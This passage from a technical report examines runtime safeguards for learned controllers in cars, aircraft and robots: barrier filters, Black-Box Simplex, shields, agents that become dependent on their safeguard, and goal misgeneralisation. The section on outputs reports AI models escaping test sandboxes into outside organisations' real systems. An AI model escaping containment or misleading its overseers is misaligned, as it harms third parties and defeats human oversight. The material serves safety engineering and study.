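The first half picks, from the set $U$ of commands the actuators can carry out, the one closest to the agent's request, with the double bars denoting the distance between two commands. The second half is the barrier condition. The function $h(x)$ is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, so it measures how much room is left. The term $L_f h(x)$ is the rate at which $h$ changes without any command, and $L_g h(x)\,u$ is what the command adds to that rate. The function $\alpha$ is zero when $h$ is zero and increases with $h$. The condition therefore allows $h$ to decrease quickly far from the edge but not at all at the edge, so the vehicle never leaves the safe set.

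For the car, the room left is the spare distance $h = d - v^2/2b$. With $\alpha(h) = h$ (taking one second as the time scale), the barrier condition reduces to a limit on the acceleration $a$:

$$a \le b\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At 20 m/s, with an agent that always requests 3 m/s², the filter gives the following results.

| Gap to the wall | Spare distance | Acceleration sent to the car |
|---|---|---|
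| 72 m or more | 32 m or more | 3 m/s², as requested |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 (constant speed) |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter also needs a command to choose from. In every state of the safe set, at least one command in $U$ has to satisfy the barrier condition:

$$\sup_{u \in U}\left[L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u\right] \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left-hand side is the best rate of change that any available command can achieve. The car passes this test because the limit never falls below −5 m/s² while the spare distance is zero or more. But a filter is as vulnerable to a wrong model as a switch is. For example, a car whose brakes deliver only 4 m/s² cannot brake as hard as the last row of the table requires.

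Hobbs, Mote and colleagues offer a version that allows for some error in the model. They add a disturbance $w$, such as wind or a misjudged braking force, to the vehicle's motion and require the barrier condition to hold for every $w$ in a set $W$. The guarantee then covers errors within the bounds the engineers chose for $W$, but the safe set is smaller.

The paper also compared both designs on a simulated vehicle that starts at rest near an obstacle while its controller demands full acceleration. The switches went straight from full acceleration to full braking, while the filters eased off gradually and left slightly more room. The paper acknowledges that the simulated fallback path of one switching version crossed the safety limit because the safeguard looked one step ahead before it began to simulate, and it suggests adding a buffer.

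Filters can also handle commands that are dangerous only in combination, such as a hard pull with a fast roll, because one condition can cover both. In 2022, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues hoped that Have Leash would be the first flight test of a filter on a full-scale aircraft, with the envelope monitor and the safety pilot still in place as backups.

### When nobody has verified the fallback

Simplex needs a fallback controller that engineers have proved safe, but they have no direct way to construct one for vehicles with nonlinear dynamics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed the need for this proof in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems). Their fallback controller can be a neural network, and it can make mistakes.

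At each step, the fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands, starting with the agent's chosen command. A decision module simulates the sequence. If the vehicle would stay safe throughout, and would still be safe if the last command continued forever, the module stores the sequence and sends its first command. If the sequence fails this check, or the check runs late, the module discards it and sends the next command from the last sequence it approved. That older sequence is still usable because the module checked it to the end.

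Mehmood and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe whatever either controller does, provided that it starts with one permanently safe sequence and that the module accepts only permanently safe ones. A module that rejected every proposal would meet these conditions, but the agent would never have control. They therefore also prove that the agent keeps control throughout if it requests only commands from which recovery is possible and the other controller and the module perform perfectly.

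Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated groups of F-16s. The aircraft start evenly spaced on a circle and fly towards the opposite side, so without intervention they would collide in the middle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that compress the lookup table of a collision avoidance system whose designers had mainly considered two aircraft at a time. The team ran the networks alone and then inside Black-Box Simplex, with a minimum distance of 1,500 feet between aircraft.

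| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

In the groups of three and fifteen, the safeguard made up for a bad fallback. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but turned the aircraft much further from their courses than necessary, and Black-Box Simplex interfered less. The margin with fifteen aircraft was only half a foot, but it was measured from 1,500 feet, which is three times the horizontal distance that counts as a near collision.

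The bigger limitation is that the decision module predicted with the same model that moved the simulated aircraft, so the study could not test the effect of a wrong model. Mehmood and colleagues allowed for error in a simpler test with seven small robots, where calculating every position the robots might reach took about two milliseconds. They describe this kind of calculation as intractable for large nonlinear systems, and fifteen F-16s have 240 state variables in total. The aircraft result therefore holds for almost any controller, but only if the engineers have an exact model of the aircraft.

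The permanently safe starting sequence has every aircraft circle clockwise forever. A real F-16 would eventually run out of fuel, so somebody would have to take over and land it.

### The aviation standard

ASTM, an international standards body, has turned the switching design into guidance for aircraft certification. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), which ASTM lists as active, replaced a 2017 edition that covered only the flight behaviour of uncrewed aircraft. The committee wrote the 2021 edition mainly for uncrewed aircraft but says it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems. The practice allows a human to take the place of either the unproven controller or the fallback. It does not cover the integration of hardware and software.

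The standard describes four components around the unproven controller. An input manager checks the data, a monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch selects whose command goes out, and one or more recovery functions act as fallbacks. Designers have to develop all four to the level of rigour that a safety assessment demands, so the work of certification moves to them from the network. The designer also has to work out where the arrangement is effective:

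$$D_{RTA} = \left(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\right) \cap \left(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\right)$$

$D_{RF_i}$ is the set of conditions in which recovery function $i$ reliably keeps the aircraft safe or restores what the controller was providing, and $D_{M_j}$ is the set in which monitor $j$ reliably detects misbehaviour. The aircraft's behaviour is bounded only where the two kinds of set overlap, and designers must not use the arrangement outside that overlap.

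Analysts would do better to apply this formula separately to each hazard. Read literally, it counts a condition as covered if a recovery function and any monitor both work there, even if that monitor checks for ground collision while the agent is heading for another aircraft.

ASTM also advises designers not to use a safeguard as a substitute for designing the controller properly. Although this is not a requirement, it fits poorly with treating the agent as a component that may do anything. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues similarly say that runtime assurance is meant to add to people's confidence in the primary controller and does not remove the need for that confidence, even though their safety proof holds for any primary controller.

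### What the guarantee needs

All these designs depend on the same five conditions. The braking example shows what happens to a safeguard that uses the 56.6 m rule when each condition fails.

| Condition | How it can fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A correct estimate of the state | The speedometer reads 20 m/s when the car is doing 21 | The car needs 61.5 m |
| A sound model of the vehicle | The brakes give 4 m/s² instead of 5 | The car needs 68.2 m |
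| A safe fallback that always exists | A lorry pulls out 30 m ahead and stops | No command avoids a collision |
| Enough computing speed | A check takes a second instead of half a second | The car needs 74.4 m |
| A hazard that engineers can write as a formula | Nobody wrote a rule about traffic behind | The safeguard brakes hard in front of a lorry |

A safeguard can become dangerous when its estimate of the state is wrong. If the navigation system failed, an F-16's ground collision avoidance system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore added integrity checks that keep it from acting when something it depends on has failed. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly or its nose is too high relative to the airflow. But an agent that may issue any command could slow the aircraft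 until the safeguard stopped working and then dive. A worst-case analysis has to treat the states in which the safeguard is inactive as outside $C_S$, and another safeguard has to keep the aircraft out of them.

Estimating the state is harder still on a road, because the state includes other people. A rule about keeping two metres from pedestrians is easy to write, but applying it requires their positions, which usually come from a trained network. Herd and colleagues' detector found about 65% of the people in its test images. A safeguard that used the same detector would be no easier to verify than the agent it guarded.

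Whether a fallback exists depends on the surroundings as well as the vehicle. The lorry that pulls out at 30 m puts the car outside its safe set, although neither the agent nor the safeguard has made an error. To rule this out, engineers would have to assume something about how lorry drivers behave, or slow the car down wherever a lorry might emerge. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that an autonomous car's fallback could be to steer to the roadside and stop. That works on most roads, but not on a level crossing or beside a burning building.

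Computing speed limits how far ahead a safeguard can look. Mehmood and colleagues' simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop, and their aircraft chose a new course every two seconds. With a processor for each aircraft, a safeguard could simulate about 110 seconds of flight between decisions. A single processor simulating all fifteen in turn could cover only about seven seconds, and the aircraft started nearly a minute from the centre. In Black-Box Simplex, a late answer affects the mission but not safety, because the aircraft continue with the stored sequence. An ordinary switch has no stored sequence, so it needs a larger margin. To reduce the calculation, *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) presents a closed-form solution for filters that rely on a fallback, which would let an onboard computer evaluate a formula instead of solving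 an optimisation at every step.

### Hazards that are hard to write as formulas

The rule $d \ge 0$ is easy to write because it concerns one measurable distance at one moment. Other hazards depend on the order and duration of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) expresses rules for such hazards in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen next, always, or until something else happens. One example is that a valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds.

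An algorithm then builds the safeguard, called a shield, by solving a game. The surroundings make a move, the system responds, and the system loses if it ever reaches a state that breaks the rule. The states from which it can always avoid losing correspond to $C_S$. By keeping a car within these states, a shield can slow it long before it reaches a cliff. Temporal logic lets engineers specify more kinds of hazards, but the algorithm still needs a model of the surroundings. The model can be coarse, but it has to allow for everything the real surroundings might do.

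For some hazards, it is hard to define what counts as harm. For instance, a driverless taxi should not get in the way of an ambulance. Engineers could require it to stay ten metres from any vehicle with flashing blue lights, but a safeguard that enforced this rule perfectly would make the taxi avoid a parked police car and still let it block an ambulance fifteen metres behind it in a narrow street. The Have Leash team faced a milder version of this problem with the wake behind the lead aircraft, which they left to training and the pilot.

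Rules that work separately can also conflict. At a gap of 50 m, the filter in the braking example requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s². A second rule, meant to protect the car from a lorry close behind, might forbid braking harder than 1 m/s². No command satisfies both. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe the same kind of conflict between an aircraft's ground collision safeguard and its geofence. One design handles the most urgent threat first, so the aircraft may cross the geofence while it climbs away from the ground. A combined safeguard can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and the geofence, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop. An analysis that checks containment one hazard at a time will miss such conflicts.

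### The cost of needless overrides

Every margin that protects against a wrong model also makes the safeguard step in when nothing is wrong. The F-16 programme treated this as a safety problem because pilots could turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so.

The designers therefore measured how late the system could start a recovery. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started the recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers counted a recovery as free of nuisance if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. For low flying, the pilot can choose a mode with smaller buffers, which reduces the protection.

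If people tolerated the same 1.5 seconds in a car at a steady 20 m/s, the safeguard could step in at any gap below 70 m. The 68.2 m rule would be just within that limit, but a rule designed for braking at 3 m/s² would step in at about 87 m and annoy people. The tolerance for false alarms therefore limits how pessimistic the model can be, and so how much error the guarantee can cover. The right balance varies between machines. Lift doors can reopen unnecessarily many times a day, since people can take the stairs, but failing to detect someone in the doorway is serious.

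ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and write it into the specification. The rate will depend partly on the agent. An agent that stays well inside the limits seldom triggers the safeguard, so its designers can set wide margins. One that constantly operates at the limits gives its operators a reason to narrow the margins or switch the safeguard off. An agent trained with a safeguard in place may also have come to depend on it.

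## Whether the assumptions about inputs and outputs hold

A list of inputs and outputs doesn't distinguish an agent that depends on its safeguard from one that could fly safely alone, and it can miss other things too. Treating a network as a black box means assuming that its interface describes everything that passes between the network and the rest of the system, and that this description stays true after testing. That comes to about ten assumptions, most of which engineers can check separately.

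The table marks which of the ten assumptions an analyst still needs after assuming that the agent may issue any command. What the agent observes then no longer matters, but the safeguard also has inputs, and they often come from the same sensors. An analyst who relies on measured behaviour needs all ten to hold in use as they did in the tests.

| Assumption | Needed if the agent may issue any command? |
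|---|---|
| The list of inputs is complete | For the safeguard only |
| Input values stay in the expected range | For the safeguard only |
| The analysis covers faulty sensors | For the safeguard only |
| Memory of past observations counts as an input | For the safeguard only |
| The agent has no output channels beyond those listed | Yes |
| Limits cover combinations and sequences of commands | Yes |
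| Messages to people count as outputs | Yes |
| Timing is bounded | Yes |
| The weights stay fixed | No |
| The agent and the safeguard do not fail together | Yes |

### What goes into the network

Analysts usually list a learned agent's inputs from its sensors, but the agent may have other inputs. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simulated quadrotor. Besides the state of the machine, the agents received the average time between recent commands and a flag showing whether the safeguard had overridden the last one. If engineers later widen the safeguard's margins, it will override and set the flag more often, and the agent's commands may change even when every sensor reads as it did in the tests. The paper discloses the flag, but an analyst whose diagram showed no link from the safeguard back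 to the agent would not know to test again.

Suppose an unlisted input has the same value in every test but a different value on 2% of real flights, and the agent fails on half of those flights. The agent will then fail on 1% of real flights, and a million test flights without a failure would not reveal this. Probabilistic contracts have the same weakness because they average only over the situations someone has defined.

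Inputs can also leave the range the tests covered. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots for a game in which one player tries to reach a line and the other tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. A policy trained with a standard method for limiting violations won 63% of its games in simulation against other trained policies. On a real robot against a human, it succeeded in 3 of 20 trials. The human made moves the policy had not met in training, but a real robot also differs from a simulated one, and the trials do not separate these two possible causes. The team's own policy, which kept a safeguard on, won 77.5% of its games in simulation and 14 of 20 trials against the human.

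Checking each input against a minimum and a maximum would probably not have caught this. The policies receive 62 numbers at every step. If each stayed within its usual range 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 62 would do so only $0.99^{62}$, or about 54%, of the time. Real readings are correlated, so the true share is higher, but it is still common for at least one value to be unusual. Sometimes every reading is normal but the combination is new.

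A faulty sensor may report a value that is wrong but quite ordinary. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, simulated a spacecraft that has to dock with another one from 100 to 150 metres away. Its speed limit falls as it gets closer:

$$v \le 0.2 + 0.00205\,d$$

The safeguard limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target, and at 100 metres the limit is 0.41 m/s. Arriving within 20 metres at more than 0.2 m/s counts as a crash. If the position reading freezes at 100 metres while the spacecraft keeps moving, the safeguard will keep allowing 0.41 m/s, about twice the crash speed. A range check would miss the fault because 100 metres is a normal distance. Comparing the position with the speed would expose it, because a spacecraft moving at 0.4 m/s cannot stay 100 metres away. Hamilton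 and colleagues assume that the agent always receives the true state, and they leave sensor noise for later work.

#### Memory as an input

The internal state that many agents keep from one moment to the next is a memory, and no list of sensors contains it. In symbols, the network computes

$$u_t = \pi(o_t, m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = g(m_t, o_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the command, $o_t$ the present observation, $m_t$ the memory, and $g$ the part of the network that updates it. The command can therefore depend on every observation since the start. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, sketch a simple case. An agent sees either orange or blue early on, and much later it has to choose between two actions, one of which is right after orange and the other after blue. At the moment of choice the observations are identical. A tester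 who recorded only those would see the agent do opposite things in what looked like the same situation.

If the agent's computer restarts halfway, the agent loses its memory and has to choose without knowing the colour. Tests that begin each stage afresh, as Senczyszyn and colleagues' obstacle tests did, would also deprive an agent with memory of what it would have remembered from earlier in the flight. A tester also can't try every history, because even a single yes-or-no observation at each step allows about $10^{15}$ histories over fifty steps.

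The safeguard may need a memory too. The one Carr and colleagues use tracks every state the system could be in, given everything observed so far, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. If the wrong choice after orange or blue were dangerous, a safeguard with no record of the colour would have to forbid both actions. Carr and colleagues' safeguard therefore also keeps the agent out of situations where no action would be allowed. As with other shields, its model has to allow for everything that can happen in the real system.

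### What comes out

If an analyst assumes that the agent may issue any command, the list of outputs matters more than anything about the inputs, because no safeguard covers a channel that nobody listed. People can also list an open channel as closed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's AI models got into outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and one case from January came to light only in August. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has also disclosed that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment.

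A flight controller that outputs three numbers has far fewer ways to reach other systems than a model that can run programs. But the open connection in Anthropic's tests came from a mistake in the set-up, and an aircraft can contain the same sort of mistake, such as a maintenance port left connected or a data link that accepts messages from the agent's computer. Engineers will not find it by reading the design, which shows the channel as closed. They have to try sending something through the channel from the agent's side.

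Limits on single values leave gaps, as Bowers and Thomas found when the XQ-58A's limiters checked neither combinations of commands nor their changes over time. Adding a limit on how fast a command may change helps only partly, because a small, slow swing can satisfy both limits and still do damage. A structure with 5% damping that is under a push at its natural frequency ends up moving about ten times as far as it would under the same push held steady:

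$$\text{amplification} = \frac{1}{2\zeta} = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.05} = 10$$

Here $\zeta$ is the damping. A limiter that caps each push at a fifth of the breaking load would still allow a sequence of pushes that breaks the structure.

Some bad sequences, such as rapid switching between the agent and the safeguard, come from the two acting together. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that an agent unaware of its safeguard can cause this switching by repeatedly requesting an unsafe command. Each request might look the same as the last, and each override would be correct, so an analyst would have to look at the commands that reach the vehicle to see the oscillation.

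Messages to people are also outputs, because people act on them. The four types of unsafe control action fit them fairly well. An agent that should ask the pilot to take over might never ask, or it might ask needlessly so often that pilots stop listening. It might ask too late. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond, an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second covers half a kilometre in that time. Or the agent might withdraw the request before the pilot has control.

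A limiter cannot keep the agent's messages true. If the agent may send any message at any time, the crew's procedures have to be safe even when a message is false, and the crew needs a source that does not pass through the agent for anything that matters. For example, the switch that selects between pilot and agent could drive the light that shows who is flying. A light is also much easier to analyze than text, because it has only two states, while text from an agent can give the crew a plausible reason not to intervene.

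### Timing, weights and shared failures

Interface descriptions often give the rate at which commands arrive, but an average rate is a weak indicator of safety. Haroon and colleagues trained agents that choose each command and how long to hold it. On the pendulum, the trained agent held its commands for 0.397 seconds on average and kept the pendulum up. A conventional controller that issued a command every 0.397 seconds lost control, as did its counterparts on the cart and the quadrotor, after 1.1 to 2.4 seconds on average.

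The reason is that a small lean grows by itself. For this pendulum the time constant is 0.258 seconds, so in 0.397 seconds without a correction the lean grows by a factor of

$$e^{0.397/0.258} \approx 4.7$$

The trained agent acted often when the pendulum was leaning and seldom when it was nearly upright. Both controllers averaged about 2.5 commands a second, but only one of them worked. The analysis therefore needs the longest safe gap between commands in each state, and a safeguard that takes over when a gap exceeds it. The study used a similar safeguard, which substitutes its own command and returns to the shortest interval if it predicts trouble.

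Retraining a network, or letting it continue learning in service, weakens the evidence from earlier tests but not a worst-case analysis. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect safeguard keeps the vehicle safe under any sequence of policies, including the poor ones at the start of training. Their proof assumes that the vehicle itself doesn't change. Many safeguards now contain trained networks, and the weights of those networks must also stay fixed. Even with fixed weights, an agent's behaviour can change if it has a memory.

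The last assumption in the table is easy to make without noticing, by multiplying two probabilities. Suppose the agent sends a dangerous command on one flight in a thousand and the safeguard fails one time in a thousand. If the failures are independent, they coincide once in a million flights. If one in twenty of the agent's dangerous commands has a cause that also disables the safeguard, the figure is about

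$$0.001 \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001) \approx 0.00005$$

That is once in 20,000 flights, or fifty times as often.

In Wu and colleagues' game, several shared causes could make a robot's policy and safeguard fail together. Both receive the same 62 numbers as input. In the trials with a human, both got their positions from the same tracking system and ran on the same small onboard computer, fifty times a second. A tracking error would give both the wrong positions, and a policy that took too long would use up the safeguard's share of each 20-millisecond cycle. Separate sensors and processors would remove these causes but add some weight and expense. They would not correct errors that both networks learned in simulation, such as those from a simulator that is wrong about how a robot slips.

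### Agents that come to rely on the safeguard

Training can also link the two failures by producing an agent that behaves well only while the safeguard is on. Hamilton and colleagues tested this on 880 agents, in 88 set-ups with ten random seeds each. The seed fixes the random choices made during training, which can change the results a great deal. They wanted a fairer comparison of safe training methods because they had found that most of the gains other researchers claimed disappeared once every method faced the same conditions.

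The agents had to keep a pendulum upright or dock the spacecraft, in two or three dimensions. The safeguard was either a switch or a filter. Each came in an "explicit" version, with the safe set worked out beforehand, and an "implicit" one that simulates the fallback in flight. There were five ways to train:

- with no safeguard and no penalty
- with no safeguard, but with a penalty for breaking a safety limit
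- with a safeguard and no penalty
- with a safeguard, and a penalty whenever it steps in
- with a safeguard whose corrected commands the agent learns from as if they were its own

Hamilton and colleagues used two learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns from the commands of the policy it is currently improving. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also learns from stored experience and rewards the agent for trying varied commands. Combining two docking tasks, four safeguards, five ways to train and the two algorithms gave 80 set-ups. The pendulum task, with one safeguard, four ways to train and the same two algorithms, added eight. Each trained agent then ran its task 100 times with the safeguard on and 100 times with it off.

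One study found that agents sometimes become dependent on the safeguard. The table gives the share of runs in which PPO agents docked successfully in two dimensions, first with the safeguard on and then with it off.

| Safeguard | Trained with safeguard, no penalty | Trained with safeguard and penalty | Trained with neither | Trained with penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switch | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% | 60% → 47% | 67% → 68% |
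| Implicit switch | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% | 73% → 27% | 91% → 93% |
| Explicit filter | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% | 61% → 37% | 68% → 69% |
| Implicit filter | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% | 49% → 20% | 78% → 76% |

With three of the four safeguards, agents trained without a penalty docked in more than 90% of runs when the safeguard was on and in about a third or fewer when it was off. They had learned to fly too fast. The explicit filter changed the agent's command in 88% of time steps, and when it was off, the agents broke a speed limit in 92% of time steps.

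Hamilton and colleagues recommend the explicit switch as the design that avoids dependence on the safeguard, but the recommendation holds up better for agents that were also trained with a penalty. Agents trained with the switch but no penalty broke a speed limit in about two-thirds of time steps once the safeguard was off. They still docked, because success depends on the speed at the end, so they had become dependent on the safeguard for safety but not for docking. Agents trained with both the switch and the penalty broke a limit in only about one time step per run.

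Learning from the corrected commands worked badly for PPO. On the pendulum, agents trained this way lasted all 200 time steps with the safeguard on and about 65 with it off. In the docking tasks they hardly ever succeeded, even with the safeguard on. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence on the safeguard is more common with PPO than with SAC. That is hard to judge from the docking results, because SAC agents seldom docked in any set-up, so removing the safeguard could not lower their success rate much.

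#### How strong the evidence is

A drop in success when the safeguard is switched off does not by itself prove that training caused dependence. Agents trained with neither a safeguard nor a penalty also docked far more often with the implicit switch on, 73% against 27%, although they had never trained with it. Their training had not taught them the speed limit, and training with a safeguard but no penalty does not teach it either. The case for dependence is stronger for the filters, where the drop was two to three times as large in agents that had trained with the safeguard as in those that had not.

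The table also shows how noisy the results are. An agent trained and tested without a safeguard never encounters any of the four designs, so the second figures in the column for agents trained with neither should be four repeats of one experiment, yet they range from 20% to 47%. The fall from 96% to 23% is much larger than that spread, but the ranking of the safeguards rests partly on smaller differences.

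Hamilton and colleagues don't report how many agents were dependent. They infer from the wide spread of results that only some seeds produced dependence. But the standard deviation they report for the 34% success rate, 0.47, is what any yes-or-no outcome with that average has, since $\sqrt{0.34 \times 0.66} \approx 0.47$. It is consistent with either ten agents that each dock a third of the time or three or four that always dock and six or seven that never do. An engineer would want to know which, because in the second case it might be enough to train several agents and keep a good one.

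In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), three simulated vehicles had to reach their goals among four obstacles. After training under a safety filter with the SAC algorithm, they collided in 98.3% of runs without the filter, compared with 8.0% for the IQL algorithm.

The paper attributes the collisions to "action aliasing". In the braking example from the previous section, the filter applies full braking at a gap of 40 metres whether the agent asks to accelerate, coast or brake. The car moves the same way each time, so the reward is the same, and the agent can't learn from it that accelerating there is a mistake. Penalizing each override lowers the reward for accelerating. In the docking tasks, the penalty was only 0.001 per time step, against a reward of 1 for docking.

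### Keeping the same safeguard on

Oh and colleagues start from the same fact and draw a more cheerful conclusion. If the safeguard makes every unsafe request harmless, an agent that never learned to avoid unsafe requests has lost nothing, as long as the safeguard stays on. They consider a perfect safeguard $S$, which leaves every safe command alone and replaces every unsafe one:

$$S(x,u) = u \;\text{ if } u \in U_{safe}(x), \qquad S(x,u) \in U_{safe}(x) \;\text{ otherwise}$$

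Here $U_{safe}(x)$ contains the commands after which the vehicle can still stay safe for ever. Let $V^{\pi}(x)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ from state $x$, and $V_S^{\pi}(x)$ the same total when its commands pass through the safeguard. Then

$$\max_{\pi} V_S^{\pi}(x) = \max_{\pi \text{ safe}} V^{\pi}(x)$$

The proof relies on two properties of the safeguard. It leaves a safe policy's commands unchanged, so training with the safeguard on can find the best safe policy's behavior. It also lets only safe commands reach the vehicle, whatever the agent requests, so no agent behind it can do better than the best safe policy.

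The theorem describes where training ends up if it finds the best policy, but not how long that takes. It also assumes that the vehicle starts in a safe state and that its dynamics don't change. The hardest condition to meet is the perfect safeguard. Oh and colleagues note that the exact method of computing one does not scale beyond about six continuous state variables, and their own test, a simulated car, has more than 40, so they used two approximations. One simulated its fallback and allowed no violations, and the agents trained behind it scored as well as or better than agents trained in other ways. That safeguard could rely on the car being safe once it has stopped, which is not true of an aircraft. The other used a learned estimate of which states are safe and allowed some violations, though fewer than training without a safeguard.

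Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to two opponents and test what happens when the safeguard is added to policies trained without it. In a version of the game where both robots race for a line, adding the safeguard made the robots safer by up to 22 percentage points and changed their win rates by at most 7. In the attack and defence version, three of the four policies won less often with the safeguard, and the best of them fell from 68% to 46%. These policies kept proposing commands that the safeguard rejected. The policy trained with the safeguard won most often in both versions.

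Even so, it broke a safety rule in about one in ten simulated games and in 3 of the 20 trials with a human. A learned safeguard can therefore greatly improve performance without coming close to the theorem's guarantee.

#### When each side is right

Oh and colleagues are right when a vehicle always operates with the safeguard it trained with and that safeguard is nearly perfect. A poor safeguard can make a capable agent fail. In Hamilton and colleagues' three-dimensional docking task, PPO agents trained with a penalty and no safeguard docked in 80% of runs on their own. With the implicit filter on, they docked in 3%, because the filter changed their command at every time step.

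Hamilton and colleagues are right about any vehicle that may have to operate without its safeguard. This is fairly common on real machines. The F-16's ground collision system is inactive during landing, pilots turn off systems that annoy them, and computers fail. An agent trained under a safeguard may then perform worst when nothing is there to correct it.

An analyst who assumes that the agent may issue any command has already allowed for an agent that behaves unsafely without its safeguard. A safety case counts the safeguard twice if it treats the safeguard as protection against a bad agent and also treats the agent's good record, earned with the safeguard on, as protection against a failed safeguard. For Have Leash, Hobbs and colleagues require the network to train with penalties or with the runtime assurance switched on, treating the two as alternatives. Results from Hamilton and colleagues,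 including Hobbs, suggest that only the penalties reliably teach the agent to stay within limits on its own.

Dependence also means the safeguard has to work more often. Suppose each intervention has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. An agent that needs the safeguard once per flight would meet a failure on one flight in 10,000. An agent that needs it 288 times per flight, the average for the explicit filter with agents trained without a penalty, would meet one on about one flight in 35. But the number of interventions can overstate dependence, because a filter starts to act before a limit is near. The same filter changed 135 commands per run for agents trained with a penalty and no safeguard, yet without the filter those agents broke a limit in only about one time step per run. Counting broken limits in simulation with the safeguard off is a better measure.

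A learned agent does not always become dependent on its safeguard. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the safeguard of a drifting car corrected the agent heavily in early training and less as training continued and the agent's own commands became smoother. This suggests that the agent had learned some of the limits, although only a drive without the safeguard could confirm it.

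Engineers who expect to lose the safeguard at some point can also prepare the agent for it. Carr and colleagues trained agents on six small tasks and counted the runs that broke a safety rule after training. Agents that never had a safeguard broke a rule in 1,023 runs on average. The count was 502 for agents whose safeguard was switched off abruptly after 1,000 training runs, and 5 for agents whose safeguard acted with a gradually falling probability. Agents that kept their safeguard never broke a rule. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* trained the policy to imitate a controller with the filter's corrections applied, after which the three vehicles no longer collided when the filter was removed. When the same policy steered sixteen vehicles, a number it had never trained with, between 2% and 13% of runs still ended in a collision.

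## Whether internal behaviour creates hazards that outside analysis misses

The docking agents that flew too fast with a filter in place had learned a habit that no list of inputs and outputs would show. Analysts who had covered every possible sequence of outputs would not need to know about the habit, but real analyses are finite and leave gaps in three places.

An analyst who lists the unsafe commands a learned system could issue, without looking inside it, may leave some out. For a kitchen robot, the analyst would list collisions, trapped fingers and dropped knives, but might not think of the robot competently fetching the wrong thing. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a set of robustness tests for simulated robot arms, describes such a case. The instruction asked for tomato sauce, but the arm carried out the butter task it had learned in that scene. That mistake was harmless, but a hospital robot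 could make the same one with two bottles of medicine.

An outside analysis may list an unsafe command but give the wrong cause, leading engineers to choose the wrong remedy. For example, a rule that forces a carrier landing when fuel runs low is suitable if the agent has misjudged the crosswind, but not if it has detected a real obstruction on the deck.

A sequence of commands may be harmful even if each command is acceptable. For example, Bowers and Thomas found that the XQ-58A's limiters would have let through a growing oscillation.

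### Learning the wrong aim

An agent can score well in training and still have learned an aim that its designers did not intend. In a new situation, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue that aim. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin always lay at the far right end, next to a wall. When the team then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

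Let $\pi_{coin}$ be a policy that heads for the coin, $\pi_{right}$ one that heads right, and $J_{train}$ the average reward over the training levels. If the two policies are equally good at avoiding enemies, then

$$J_{train}(\pi_{coin}) = J_{train}(\pi_{right})$$

The reward function was correct, but it cannot favour one policy over the other because both collect the coin. The outcome therefore depends on which policy is easier for the network to learn. Senczyszyn and colleagues could propose a larger penalty for a drone that flew too close to trees, but changing the size of the coin's reward would not help here.

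Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to find out which wrong aim the agent had learned. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so its aim was to move right, not to reach the wall. The training system also contains a critic, a network that estimates future reward. Its estimate was highest just before the wall and hardly changed with whether a coin was visible. The agent and the critic had therefore learned different wrong aims.

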